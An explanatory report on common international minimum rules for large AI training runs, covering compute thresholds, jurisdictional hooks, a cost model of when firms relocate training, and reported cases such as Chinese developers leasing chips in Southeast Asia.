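# Common international minimum rules for large AI training runs, and whether firms move to avoid them

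## What is a minimum requirement on AI training, and what can a firm move to avoid it?

A minimum requirement on AI training, usually called a floor, is a safety rule that several governments agree to impose on companies that train very large AI models. Each government can demand more. To train a model, a developer has computers process huge quantities of text, images or other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve. The largest models need tens of thousands of specialised chips running together for months. Only a few companies can do this, and only once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on possible institutions for governing AI.

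Those companies have some choice about where they work, which makes it difficult for a government to regulate alone. OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage", choosing a location for its lighter rules, will push AI development towards countries with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes this warning sceptically. If the other likely locations imposed the same minimum, a company would have less to gain by leaving. How much less depends on what the rule requires and which part of the business would have to move.

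### Measuring a training run

Most rules and proposals of this kind identify large training runs by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures chip speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, not its speed.

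The arithmetic is simple. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula as

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the share of that peak that the chips achieve in practice. Take a company that runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that. Then

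C = 100,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip close to 10^15 operations a second, typical utilisation between 20% and 60%, and the usual length of a leading training run at two to four months. Utilisation falls below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. Elon Musk's company xAI had a cluster of 100,000 H100s in July 2024. Such a cluster has a peak speed of 10^20 operations a second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) reports that regulatory proposals cite the same figure for limits on cluster size.

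A regulator can also estimate the total without knowing anything about the chips. For most language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of text) the model trains on. Erben and colleagues used this method for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% below a much more detailed calculation. A regulator who has both figures can check one against the other. The European Commission (2025) accepts any method that is accurate to within 30%.

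Deciding what to count is harder. The Commission includes the computing used to generate a developer's private synthetic data, even data the developer discards. It leaves out safety evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one, a technique known as distillation. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count the parent's training, because otherwise a developer can make a capable model appear to have needed little computing. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, would count only the main training run and ignore later refinements, which they regard as small and impractical to keep re-measuring. Two countries could therefore both set a legal threshold of 10^26 and cover different models. A common minimum needs a shared counting rule as well as a shared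 number, or a firm could fall below one country's threshold without moving anything.

### Why regulators chose this measure

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order that President Trump has since revoked used 10^26. The example run is above both.

The main attraction of a compute threshold is that a regulator can apply it before training starts. A test of what a model can do has to wait until the model exists, but a company about to commit 100,000 chips for three months has already planned the run in detail. Erben and colleagues think a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the main run starts that it will cross a threshold. A regulator can therefore ask for precautions, such as protection against theft of the model, while there is still time to put them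 in place.

Compute also roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and the size of its prediction errors, and smaller errors tend to go with better performance on practical tasks. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the links from compute to error to capability to risk are all imperfect correlations. They still prefer compute to the alternatives, partly because a developer who cuts it to avoid a rule will usually end up with a weaker model.

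It also spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips would cost about $70 million for a 10^26 run and about $7 million for a 10^25 run. At that rate, the example run would cost a little over $200 million. University groups and most start-ups spend far less than that.

A rule could use a trigger other than training compute. The Frontier Act, a bill two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, reserves its full licensing scheme for companies with very large revenue and AI spending (thezvi's newsletter, *AI #179 Part 2*). OpenAI has suggested tracking how well its base models predict text (thezvi, *AI #197*). Training compute also has known weaknesses as a trigger. For example, it misses the computing a model uses after training, which *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) treats as the main gap in current thresholds.

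### From notification to prohibition

A company that crosses a threshold can face very different duties. The lightest is to notify the government that a large run is planned or under way. Security duties are heavier and mainly require the developer to protect the finished parameters from theft. Testing duties go further, requiring the developer to check the model for dangerous abilities and report the results. The AI Act and the revoked US order are both at roughly this level.

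An outside audit goes further, because someone other than the company checks its work. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that Google called for government-overseen audits of frontier models in June 2026. A permission requirement is stricter still, because the developer has to wait for approval. A 2024 US bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, would have required developers of lower-compute models to register and run benchmark tests, and developers of models above a higher compute threshold to submit a safety plan and get a permit. Something like a permission requirement has already appeared without a statute. Hashim describes the White House telling OpenAI in June 2026 not to release GPT-5.6 publicly yet, with officials approving customers one by one. However, that hold applied to release rather than training, and no compute threshold triggered it.

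The strictest requirement is a ban on training runs above a certain size, perhaps with an exception for an international consortium or for developers with strong evidence of safety.

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is a crude measure, so it should trigger only light duties and help regulators decide where to look, with testing determining any further requirements. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which argues that governments should be able to pause AI development, accepts compute as an indirect measure because it is objective and can be applied before a dangerous model exists. This disagreement matters because a company's incentive to move depends on what the rule requires. A company that has to notify a regulator about a $200 million run has little reason to move it, while a company whose run is prohibited can only give it up, shrink it or take it abroad.

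### Floor, cap and full harmonisation

European Union law distinguishes common rules by how much freedom they leave member states. EUR-Lex's *European Union directives* explains that under minimum harmonisation, a directive sets minimum standards and member states may set higher ones. Under maximum or full harmonisation, the common standard is also the upper limit.

A floor on AI training is minimum harmonisation, which lets members set stricter rules than the agreed ones but not weaker ones. If the members agree that any run above 10^26 FLOP needs outside testing, one member may also require a permit, and another may require testing from 10^25 FLOP, which is stricter because it covers more models. A member that requires testing only from 10^27 FLOP would be in breach. Full harmonisation would forbid the stricter rules too, so companies would have no reason to choose one member over another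 for its rules, but the more cautious governments would have to relax theirs.

A cap, which bans training runs above a stated size, is best understood as the strictest kind of floor, because members may ban smaller runs too but may not permit larger ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements, four of which give figures. The example run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would be illegal under three of those four. One prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP and another prohibits it above 10^25. The other two license runs from 10^25 FLOP and prohibit them only above 10^27, but they also cap computing speed. One sets that cap at 10^19 FLOP per second, which the example's 100,000 chips far exceed. The other sets it at 10^20, which equals the chips' combined peak speed, so the run would need a licence.

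The "minimum" in a floor refers to how strict the rules must be, not to an amount of computing that anyone must use. A rule that a company must use at least a certain share of its computing for, say, safety research is a different instrument, called a compute-allocation minimum. Governments could still include one among the duties in a floor.

### What a company can move

Four parts of an AI business can change country, and they need not go together.

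Chips are the most obvious thing a firm can move. It usually does this by building its next data centre elsewhere or renting capacity there, rather than by shipping chips it already has, and the people who use the chips can stay where they are. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, the White House science official Michael Kratsios said that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips that were either smuggled into China or accessed remotely in Thailand. If the chips were in Thailand, Moonshot and its computing were in different countries.

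The legal seat is the country where the developer is incorporated or has its headquarters. A developer can change it on paper without moving its engineers or machines. Moving research staff is a separate matter, because they have homes and families and can refuse to go. Industry testimony often conflates moving the legal seat with moving the staff. For example, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites warnings of a "brain drain" of founders and firms to the United States, Dubai and other places with a friendlier reputation.

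Last, a company can move the product launch by selling a model in some countries and delaying or withholding it in others. It gives up customers, but nobody has to relocate.

### Four ways a rule can attach to a firm

Which of these moves helps a firm depends on the legal connection a government relies on to regulate it. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) call this connection a "jurisdictional hook" and describe two that international law recognises. The territorial principle lets a state govern conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there. The nationality principle lets a state govern its citizens and companies even when they act abroad.

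An invented company makes the differences easier to see. Tern is incorporated in country A, where it also has its chips, its researchers and many of its customers. Country A wants outside testing of every training run above 10^26 FLOP. Country B has no such rule. Country A could write its law in four ways:

- A territorial rule applies because the chips or the work are inside A.
- A home-company rule applies because Tern is an A company, wherever it trains.
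- A market-access rule applies because people in A buy or use the model, wherever Tern trained it. The AI Act works like this: its duties bind any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether or not the provider is established there, as Chambers' *Navigating the EU's AI Act* explains.
- A chip-supply rule makes the sale or use of advanced chips depend on conditions, wherever the chips end up. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that access to the newest chips could depend on taking part in a common scheme.

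The table shows what happens if Tern moves one thing to B and leaves everything else in A.

| Tern moves only | Territorial rule | Home-company rule | Market-access rule | Chip-supply rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| its chips | Escapes, unless the rule also covers work that staff in A direct remotely | Bound | Bound | Bound |
| its legal seat | Bound | Escapes, unless the rule also covers firms with owners or headquarters in A | Bound | Bound |
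| its research staff | Bound, because the chips are still in A | Bound | Bound | Bound |
| its product launch | Bound | Bound | Escapes | Bound |

Moving the staff does not avoid the requirement by itself, but it makes the other moves more effective. If Tern's chips and researchers are both in B, even a broad territorial rule in A does not cover it, and a court in A would have less reason to disregard a change of legal seat as a formality.

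A rule tied to chip supply is the hardest of the four to avoid, but few governments can impose one. Koopmanschap and Barten note that ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the high-speed memory. A country cannot set conditions on chips abroad unless it or an ally has one of these firms. A market-access rule works only if Tern wants to keep selling in that country, and a home-company rule covers only companies based there. A small country that only hosts data centres is left with the territorial rule, which Tern can avoid by renting data centres elsewhere.

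Renting computing capacity in B may not put Tern beyond A's reach, because the data centre's operator may be an A company. A can order that operator to keep records or refuse service, and the order can cover chips that are already installed, which a condition on new sales may not. Richardson and colleagues catalogued 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States and found that US companies operated 18% of them, or 48% when weighted by investment. The estimate is rough because it uses investment as a stand-in for computing capacity and over half the projects had no identifiable operator.

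Now suppose A and B agree on a common minimum, so B also requires outside testing above 10^26 FLOP. Tern can still put its chips or its legal seat in B, but it would face the same requirement there. It could find lighter rules only in B, if A requires more than the minimum, or in a third country that has not joined.

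## When does a firm gain by moving?

Lighter rules in another country do not by themselves make a move worthwhile. Building or renting elsewhere costs money, the other country may have rules of its own, and the government left behind may retaliate. A company that looks only at cost will add up both sides for each training run. If it stays, it pays H, the cost of the home rule, which includes compliance work and delay. If it leaves, it pays A, the cost of the rule abroad, and M, the extra cost of doing the work there. It also risks a penalty for having moved. The expected penalty is pL, where p is the chance of a penalty and L is its size. The company stays if

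H ≤ A + M + pL

### A worked example

Take Tern, the invented company that has its chips, researchers and legal seat in one country. (A now stands for a cost, so call that country "home".) The figures are illustrative. Each week of delay costs Tern $50 million. The home rule delays a run by eight weeks and requires $20 million of testing and paperwork, so

H = 8 × 50 + 20 = $420 million.

There is no rule abroad, so A is zero, and moving costs $300 million. If Tern expects no penalty, it leaves and gains $120 million. It would stay only if the expected penalty reached $120 million, such as a one-in-five chance of losing $600 million.

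Nearly all of H in this example comes from delay. If the home regulator took five weeks instead of eight, H would fall to $270 million and Tern would stay even without an international agreement.

Now suppose the countries abroad adopt a floor that costs Tern five weeks and $10 million, or $260 million in total. Leaving now costs 260 + 300 = $560 million, which is more than $420 million, so Tern stays. It stays even though the home rule still costs three weeks and $10 million more than the floor, because that $160 million difference is less than M. Any foreign rule that cost Tern at least $120 million would have been enough to keep it at home.

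The right-hand side of the condition is also the most that home's rule can cost before Tern leaves. That limit is $300 million with no rule abroad and no penalty, and $560 million with the floor. The higher limit is $140 million more than the present home rule costs, so home could add nearly three weeks of review before Tern left. A government with strict rules therefore benefits from a floor even if the floor is weaker than its own law.

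Economists have found something similar for corporate tax. *Pareto-Improving Minimum Corporate Taxation* (Hebous and Keen, 2022) models a multinational in a high-tax country that shifts a share of its profit equal to (T − t)/δ, where T is the high rate, t is the low rate, and δ measures how costly shifting is. If T is 25% and t is 10%, a minimum of 15% cuts the shifted share by a third, even though the minimum is still well below the high rate. In the model, the high-tax country always gains when the minimum rises. Most of the evidence the paper reviews suggests that this country would then raise its own rate, much as home could adopt a stricter rule. However, the model covers profits that companies move on paper and leaves out real investment, so it supports the direction of the result for AI training but not its size.

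The example also treats M as a cost per run, but a company pays much of it only once. Suppose the move costs Tern $1.5 billion up front. That is $300 million a run over five runs, as in the example, but only $150 million a run over ten. Leaving with the floor in place then costs 260 + 150 = $410 million a run, which is just below H, so Tern leaves despite the floor. The longer a company expects to go on training, the closer the floor has to be to the home rule to keep it from leaving.

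### One holdout, and a rule that follows the product

A company that can choose among several countries compares home with the cheapest alternative. If every country but one adopts the floor, and Tern can move to the holdout for $300 million, leaving costs the same as it did before the agreement. If moving there costs $450 million because the holdout is short of electricity or cannot get chips, Tern stays. Which countries stay out therefore matters more than how many do, since a floor could survive ten holdouts with no spare power but fail because of one with plenty.

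Home can respond with a market-access rule that requires the same testing. Tern then faces the $420 million duty even if it trains in the holdout, on top of the $300 million cost of moving. It could instead give up its customers at home, so A is the cost of the duty or the profit Tern would lose by withdrawing, whichever is smaller. If Tern earns only $100 million from the model at home, moving and withdrawing costs 100 + 300 = $400 million. This is less than the $420 million duty it would face by staying, so Tern moves.

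The table shows the example in millions of dollars, with no expected penalty and H at 420.

| Case | A | M | Cost of leaving | Tern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule abroad | 0 | 300 | 300 | Leaves |
| Floor in every country abroad | 260 | 300 | 560 | Stays |
| Floor, with one holdout that is easy to reach | 0 | 300 | 300 | Leaves |
| Floor, with one holdout that is costly to reach | 0 | 450 | 450 | Stays |
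| Easy holdout, but home also regulates models sold there | 420 | 300 | 720 | Stays |
| The same, but Tern sells little at home | 100 | 300 | 400 | Leaves |
| The same, but Tern never sells the model | 0 | 300 | 300 | Leaves |

The last row shows a weakness of market-access rules. A developer can keep a model for its own staff, who may use it to write code or to help design the next model. The developer then has no sales to lose, and duties triggered by a sale don't apply. Even a model that is later sold may spend months in internal use first. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

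Existing and proposed laws differ on whether they cover models that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares four American and European frameworks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act explicitly address internal use but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. A proposed US federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would allow enforcement only after external release. Kwon and Casper read the EU's AI Act as probably covering systems that a company puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exception for scientific research. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers them. Regulators would also struggle to detect internal use, because a model that outsiders never use produces no customer complaints, press coverage or independent tests.

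### What it costs to move

M is the difference between doing the work abroad and doing it at home, and electricity accounts for much of it. How soon a company can get power matters most. In *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled the value of the same 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. In the United States it would be worth roughly $10 billion over its life. Opening a year late would reduce that by about $550 million, doubling the price of electricity by $441 million, and losing the usual state tax breaks by $338 million. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the upfront cost and sell for similar prices everywhere, so cheap land and labour save little. The typical time from approval to first operation was 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United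 Kingdom and 42 in Germany. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative and put more weight on the broad pattern than on any single figure.

M can be negative on these numbers. Leaving aside the recent war between the United States and Iran, the Emirates have a 3.5% advantage over the United States in the model, or about $350 million per site. An American company would gain by building there even if neither country had AI rules. A German company that built in the United States would get its data centre 18 months sooner, worth roughly $800 million if a year's delay costs the same in both countries.

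The condition can separate these moves from regulatory arbitrage. If both countries had the same rule and neither penalised moving, a company would move only if M were below zero, and the rule would not be the cause. If M is above zero but smaller than H − A, the company moves because of the rule. Attributing a particular move to regulation therefore requires showing that the new site was not simply a better place to build. This is a problem for the evidence on whether AI companies have moved training to escape rules. A floor would not bring back a company that left for power that was cheaper or available sooner, but it would still apply to the company's training runs in the new location if the host country had joined.

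Obstacles at home also lower M. The Carnegie Endowment study lists waits for a grid connection of up to ten years in the Netherlands and up to seven in Northern Virginia, compared with one to three years across the United States. Many developers avoid the queue by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines. This can save a year or more, but the electricity costs more and large turbines are scarce. Permit restrictions can be harder to avoid. According to *The Cheap Hours Don't Stay Cheap* (2026), New York paused permits for new data centres above 50 megawatts after requests to connect nearly 12 gigawatts had entered its queue by mid-2026. These obstacles are unrelated to AI safety, but each reduces what a company loses by leaving a place that also has a safety rule.

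Distance from users adds very little to M for a training run. Companies like to run chatbots on computers near their users, who notice if answers arrive late, but no users are waiting for answers from a model in training. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes training as far less dependent on location for this reason. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) advises planners to separate work that tolerates delay, which can go to regions with better resources, from work that has to stay near demand. It reports construction costs 40–54% higher and electricity costs 13–33% higher in regions where slow grid connections delay new capacity.

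A training run may not need to be in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt run over data centres near 23 existing gas power plants, linked by 4,800 km of optical fibre. If that works, a company could move part of a run abroad without finding one enormous foreign site.

Access to chips can outweigh all of this. Chips cost much the same wherever the supplier's government allows them to be exported, but cheap electricity doesn't help a developer that can't get them. Tariffs matter less. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a moderate tariff on servers would cost a US site $172 million, about a third of the cost of a year's delay.

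Staff add to M only if the home rule also covers work directed remotely from the home country. In that case, Tern has to either persuade its researchers to emigrate or hire new ones. The Carnegie model includes the data centre's staff but not the few hundred people who know how to train a frontier model. Moving or replacing those people may be the largest part of M for a company that wants to leave completely.

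Security risks usually raise M. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres in the Middle East. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a prolonged war would put the Emirates 7.8% behind the United States, turning the $350 million gain into a loss of nearly $800 million. Brookings adds the risks that spies steal a model's parameters and that the host government uses its own laws to demand data. A government that offers light rules to attract a data centre can also tighten them once the company has built it and can't move it. A careful company will therefore estimate A over the life of the site, not only on the day it signs.

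Companies also weigh these factors differently. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) finds that Microsoft and Oracle expand mainly where regulation and tax incentives favour them, while Google and Meta look for renewable energy and good network connections. The same rule could therefore lead one company to move but not another.

How readily companies would move is still mostly conjecture. Heim, Fist and colleagues warned in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that oversight by one country could drive both computing providers and their customers abroad, and that remote access would make this easier. They called for research on how far businesses would go to avoid oversight.

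The size of H is just as uncertain. The Carnegie figures allow a rough check on the $50 million a week in Tern's example. A new 100-megawatt data centre earns nearly $200 million a month, or about $46 million a week. But delaying its opening by a year costs only $550 million, or about $11 million a week, because most of the revenue is postponed rather than lost. At $11 million a week, the home rule would cost Tern 8 × 11 + 20 = $108 million, and Tern would stay even with no rule abroad. The $50 million figure is more plausible if the chips stand idle or a rival takes Tern's customers during the review.

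*Mutually Assured Deregulation* rejects the premise that safety oversight slows developers prohibitively. It also challenges the assumption that A is zero in China. Since July 2023, China has required security assessments before companies release generative AI models, and some analysts there fear that the rules slow Chinese companies more than Western ones.

### How governments respond

The condition treats each country's rules as fixed, but governments can change them when companies start to leave. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes this process as a game with three steps. First, a government regulates conduct on its own territory, where rules are easiest to enforce. Companies then either adapt to the rule or evade it by moving an activity somewhere laxer while still hoping to serve customers in the first country. Finally, the government either tolerates the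 evasion or extends its law beyond its borders.

Their main example of evasion is Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence in copyright law, and readers in Europe could still use the service. AI developers may be able to do the same. It is unclear whether EU copyright law covers training outside the EU, so a developer has a reason to train elsewhere even though the AI Act applies to foreign providers.

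Lancieri and colleagues cite the US CLOUD Act of 2018 as an example of how a government can respond. A court had ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in European data centres. Congress then required US providers to hand over data under a warrant or subpoena wherever they stored it. In the condition, this raised A to the level of H, so storing the data abroad no longer helped.

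Within one country, the game can end in four ways:

- The government does not regulate, because it sees little harm or thinks enforcement would cost too much.
- Companies comply, because evasion is too expensive or they expect the government to close the gap.
- Some companies comply and others evade, and the government puts up with it.
- Companies withdraw from the market.

The condition predicts the third outcome when M varies between companies. Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is fairly rare even among digital businesses, partly because companies anticipate the third step. Evasion is easiest for products that a company can deliver over the internet and hardest for those that depend on large physical assets, which a government can seize. AI training has features of both, because a government can seize a data centre on its territory, but a developer can send a finished model across a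 border in minutes.

Some governments gain when firms move to avoid the rules. In Tern's first case, moving to a country without rules saved it $120 million. The host could take most of that in taxes or local hiring and Tern would still come. That would give the host a reason to keep its rules light, while people in other countries shared the risk from whatever Tern trained there. Lancieri and colleagues give Ireland as the precedent. As technology companies settled there and created well-paid jobs, the Irish government had more reason to cut taxes and regulation further, and Luxembourg and the Netherlands matched its incentives. Heim and colleagues expected some governments, especially those sceptical of AI risks, to court AI companies in the same way. Large countries can also do this. In a later summary of their work, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold described President Trump's January 2025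 order withdrawing earlier AI safety measures as a possible invitation for companies to move to the United States.

Four further outcomes are possible when several governments are involved. Countries may keep different rules and accept some arbitrage, as they do in consumer protection. They may harmonise their rules because the differences have become too costly, as competition authorities partly did for international mergers. One large market's rule may become the standard everywhere because companies prefer to make a single product. This is known as the Brussels effect. Apple, for example, put USB-C ports on its new iPhones worldwide after the EU required them. Finally, each country may insist on its own rules, even if companies then have to build separate products or abandon some markets.

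A common floor is a partial form of harmonisation. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that broad harmonisation will emerge for AI, because governments care too much about leading in the technology. They expect fragmentation, with some cooperation inside blocs of friendly countries. In the worked example, a floor inside such a bloc would keep Tern at home only if every country outside the bloc were expensive to move to.

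### Taxes on data centres

A tax is a simple case of the same decision, because the company knows exactly what H is. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to the electricity that data centres use. Faivre and Cen (2026) warn in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that such taxes give companies a reason to move computing to another state or country. They call this "jurisdictional shopping" and think it could extend to model training, intellectual property and reported profits. If several jurisdictions adopted the tax together, less computing would leave.

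Faivre and Cen also consider taxing the use of AI services, since customers are harder to relocate than data centres. But a tax on each query or unit of text would mostly miss model training, and it could push companies to develop AI in-house to avoid paying. A tax on a data centre's electricity covers training, but a company can avoid it by building elsewhere. Governments face the same choice between a market-access rule, which is hard to avoid but can miss a model that nobody sells, and a territorial rule, which covers that model only while the chips stay in the territory.

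The Carnegie figures suggest that an electricity tax raising a US site's power costs by half would cost the site $221 million over its life, about as much as a delay of four or five months. Few companies would choose a site that took much longer to get power just to avoid that tax. But between two neighbouring states where a developer could get power equally fast, M is close to zero, and a much smaller tax could decide where the data centre goes. The same is true of safety rules, so a common minimum has most of its effect among countries that are about equally good places to build.

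## Have AI companies moved training to escape rules?

AI companies have moved training across borders because of rules, but the documented cases all involved limits on chip exports. There is no public record of a company moving a frontier training run, one at the leading edge of capability, to avoid a safety rule. Companies have threatened to leave over safety laws and held products back from some markets, and some start-ups have moved to another country. These events had different causes, and most did not involve moving training.

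### Chinese developers renting chips abroad

The clearest cases involve Chinese companies. The United States bars exports of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips to China, and in April 2025 it also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for Chinese buyers. The Financial Times reported later that year that Chinese companies had been shifting training to Southeast Asia since the April restriction. According to Jacobs's summary of that reporting, *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, Alibaba and TikTok's owner ByteDance were doing part of the training for their newest language models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia.

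Under these leases, a non-Chinese company buys the chips, installs them outside China and rents them to a Chinese developer, which uses them over the internet. The leases were legal because US rules covered where sellers shipped the chips but not who used them remotely. An earlier US regulation, the "diffusion rule", would have treated the leases as violations, but the Trump administration withdrew it in 2025 before its full restrictions took effect.

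The deals then grew much larger. *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (Tanna and Christy, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance was working with a Southeast Asian firm, Aolani Cloud, on a cluster in Malaysia that could cost more than $2.5 billion. The cluster would use Blackwell chips, Nvidia's current generation. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* adds that Aolani had been leasing older H100 chips to ByteDance since February 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* mentions a possible second site in Indonesia. By November 2026, Tencent had a deal with Oracle for even more chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

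| Company | Place | Chips | Status when reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Malaysia | H100, number not public | Leasing since February 2025 |
| ByteDance | Malaysia | About 36,000 B200 | Planned, March 2026 |
| ByteDance | Indonesia | More than 7,000 B200 | Under consideration, March 2026 |
| Tencent | Southeast Asia | 100,000, mix of types not public | Lease agreed, November 2026 |

Clusters of this size could train models that fall under existing compute thresholds. If ByteDance's 36,000 chips were only as fast as H100s and ran for 90 days at 40% of peak speed, they would perform

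36,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

That is 11 times the EU's threshold, and B200s are faster than H100s. But ByteDance also plans to use the cluster to serve customers outside China, so training may get only part of it.

Export controls were the main reason for going abroad. DeepSeek, by comparison, had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the bans and, according to Techzine, could go on training in China. The Decoder cites a report from late 2025 that DeepSeek was also training on thousands of Blackwell chips smuggled into China from data centres in Southeast Asia. If so, DeepSeek brought the chips into China instead of moving that training abroad.

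Other causes contributed. Techzine reports that demand for training capacity was outpacing China's infrastructure. ByteDance earns about a quarter of its revenue abroad and has AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle, so it would probably want some computing capacity abroad under any export policy. The Chinese government has also restricted the supply of chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, the United States now permits exports of the H200, a chip from the generation before Blackwell, but China has blocked imports to protect its own chipmakers.

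These moves show a weakness in chip-supply rules, which can bind a company wherever it trains, but only if their conditions follow the user. The US controls depended on the country of delivery, so a Chinese company could avoid them by renting chips in Malaysia. The US government moved to close this gap with a licensing rule in November 2026. Companies that trained abroad were still subject to China's own AI rules, which require a security assessment before a model's public release in China, wherever the company trained it.

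For a company in China, the export controls also worked more like a cap than a testing requirement. A developer that can't get advanced chips at home has to train a smaller model, take longer or go abroad, because more tests and paperwork won't solve the problem. The Chinese cases therefore suggest that if one country banned large training runs, its companies would quickly look for chips to rent elsewhere. They are much weaker evidence of what companies would do if a country only required tests or reports.

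### Where did Moonshot train Kimi K3?

It is harder to establish where a particular model was trained. The Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. Days later the White House official Michael Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers containing GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". In the wording Chiacu reported for Reuters, he did not link the servers to K3 specifically.

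Later accounts made that link. OODA Loop's *Moonshot AI Plans Larger Model Despite US Chip Restrictions* says Kratsios claimed that Moonshot trained K3 at a data centre in Thailand. Ryan Fedasiuk, a researcher at an American think tank, told the Hindustan Times the same in November, also citing the White House.

Other reporting describes different suppliers. According to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock At Near Two-Month Highs*, Bloomberg's sources said that the Kimi models, including K3, relied on about 20,000 Nvidia chips under an agreement with Alibaba. The sources said the chips were H200s, which Alibaba denied. The Information's sources said that Moonshot had used Blackwell chips for K3. According to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*, The Information also reported that no single supplier had enough of them, so Moonshot combined capacity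 from at least two Chinese cloud providers and improved the network between separate data centres.

These accounts could all be true, because a Chinese cloud provider can run or rent data centres abroad. They make it likely that Moonshot used Blackwell chips for K3, but they don't show how much of the run, if any, took place in Thailand. Schwartz reported that month, in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*, that the US Commerce Department had opened a formal investigation into how Chinese companies such as Moonshot get advanced chips.

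Moonshot also looked for Blackwell chips in Europe. According to Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting, the talks covered clusters of 8,000 or more chips. Two sources said Moonshot mainly wanted them to serve users, a third knew of interest in training, and none knew of a completed deal. One proposal would have required Moonshot to pay 30–50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer, because data centre operators and their lenders wanted protection in case Washington later banned such deals.

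The EU's AI Act applies to models offered in the EU, wherever they are trained. If Moonshot was already offering Kimi there, renting European chips would have added little to its legal duties, so doing so would be weak evidence that it wanted chips badly enough to accept Europe's strict AI law.

### Threats to leave

In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that the company would try to comply. Quartz quotes him as adding that "if we can't, we'll cease operating". DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) reports that he wrote on 26 May that OpenAI had no plans to leave, two days after telling journalists that the draft risked overregulating. OpenAI did not leave after the Act became law. Altman was talking about offering services in Europe. If OpenAI had withdrawn them, it would have lost its European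 customers but would not have had to move any training.

OpenAI's later warning to Britain did concern training. In its February 2025 response to a government consultation on copyright, published as OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), the company wrote that developers decide where to train "based on regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance", and that complex, expensive requirements would encourage them to go elsewhere. OpenAI was lobbying for a broad exception that would let developers copy protected works for training, so it had an interest in making it sound likely that they would leave.

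Britain had little frontier training to lose. The UK government said in its impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that it knew of no frontier models being trained in UK data centres. It knew of companies and staff in Britain who help to develop such models, but the training itself happens abroad.

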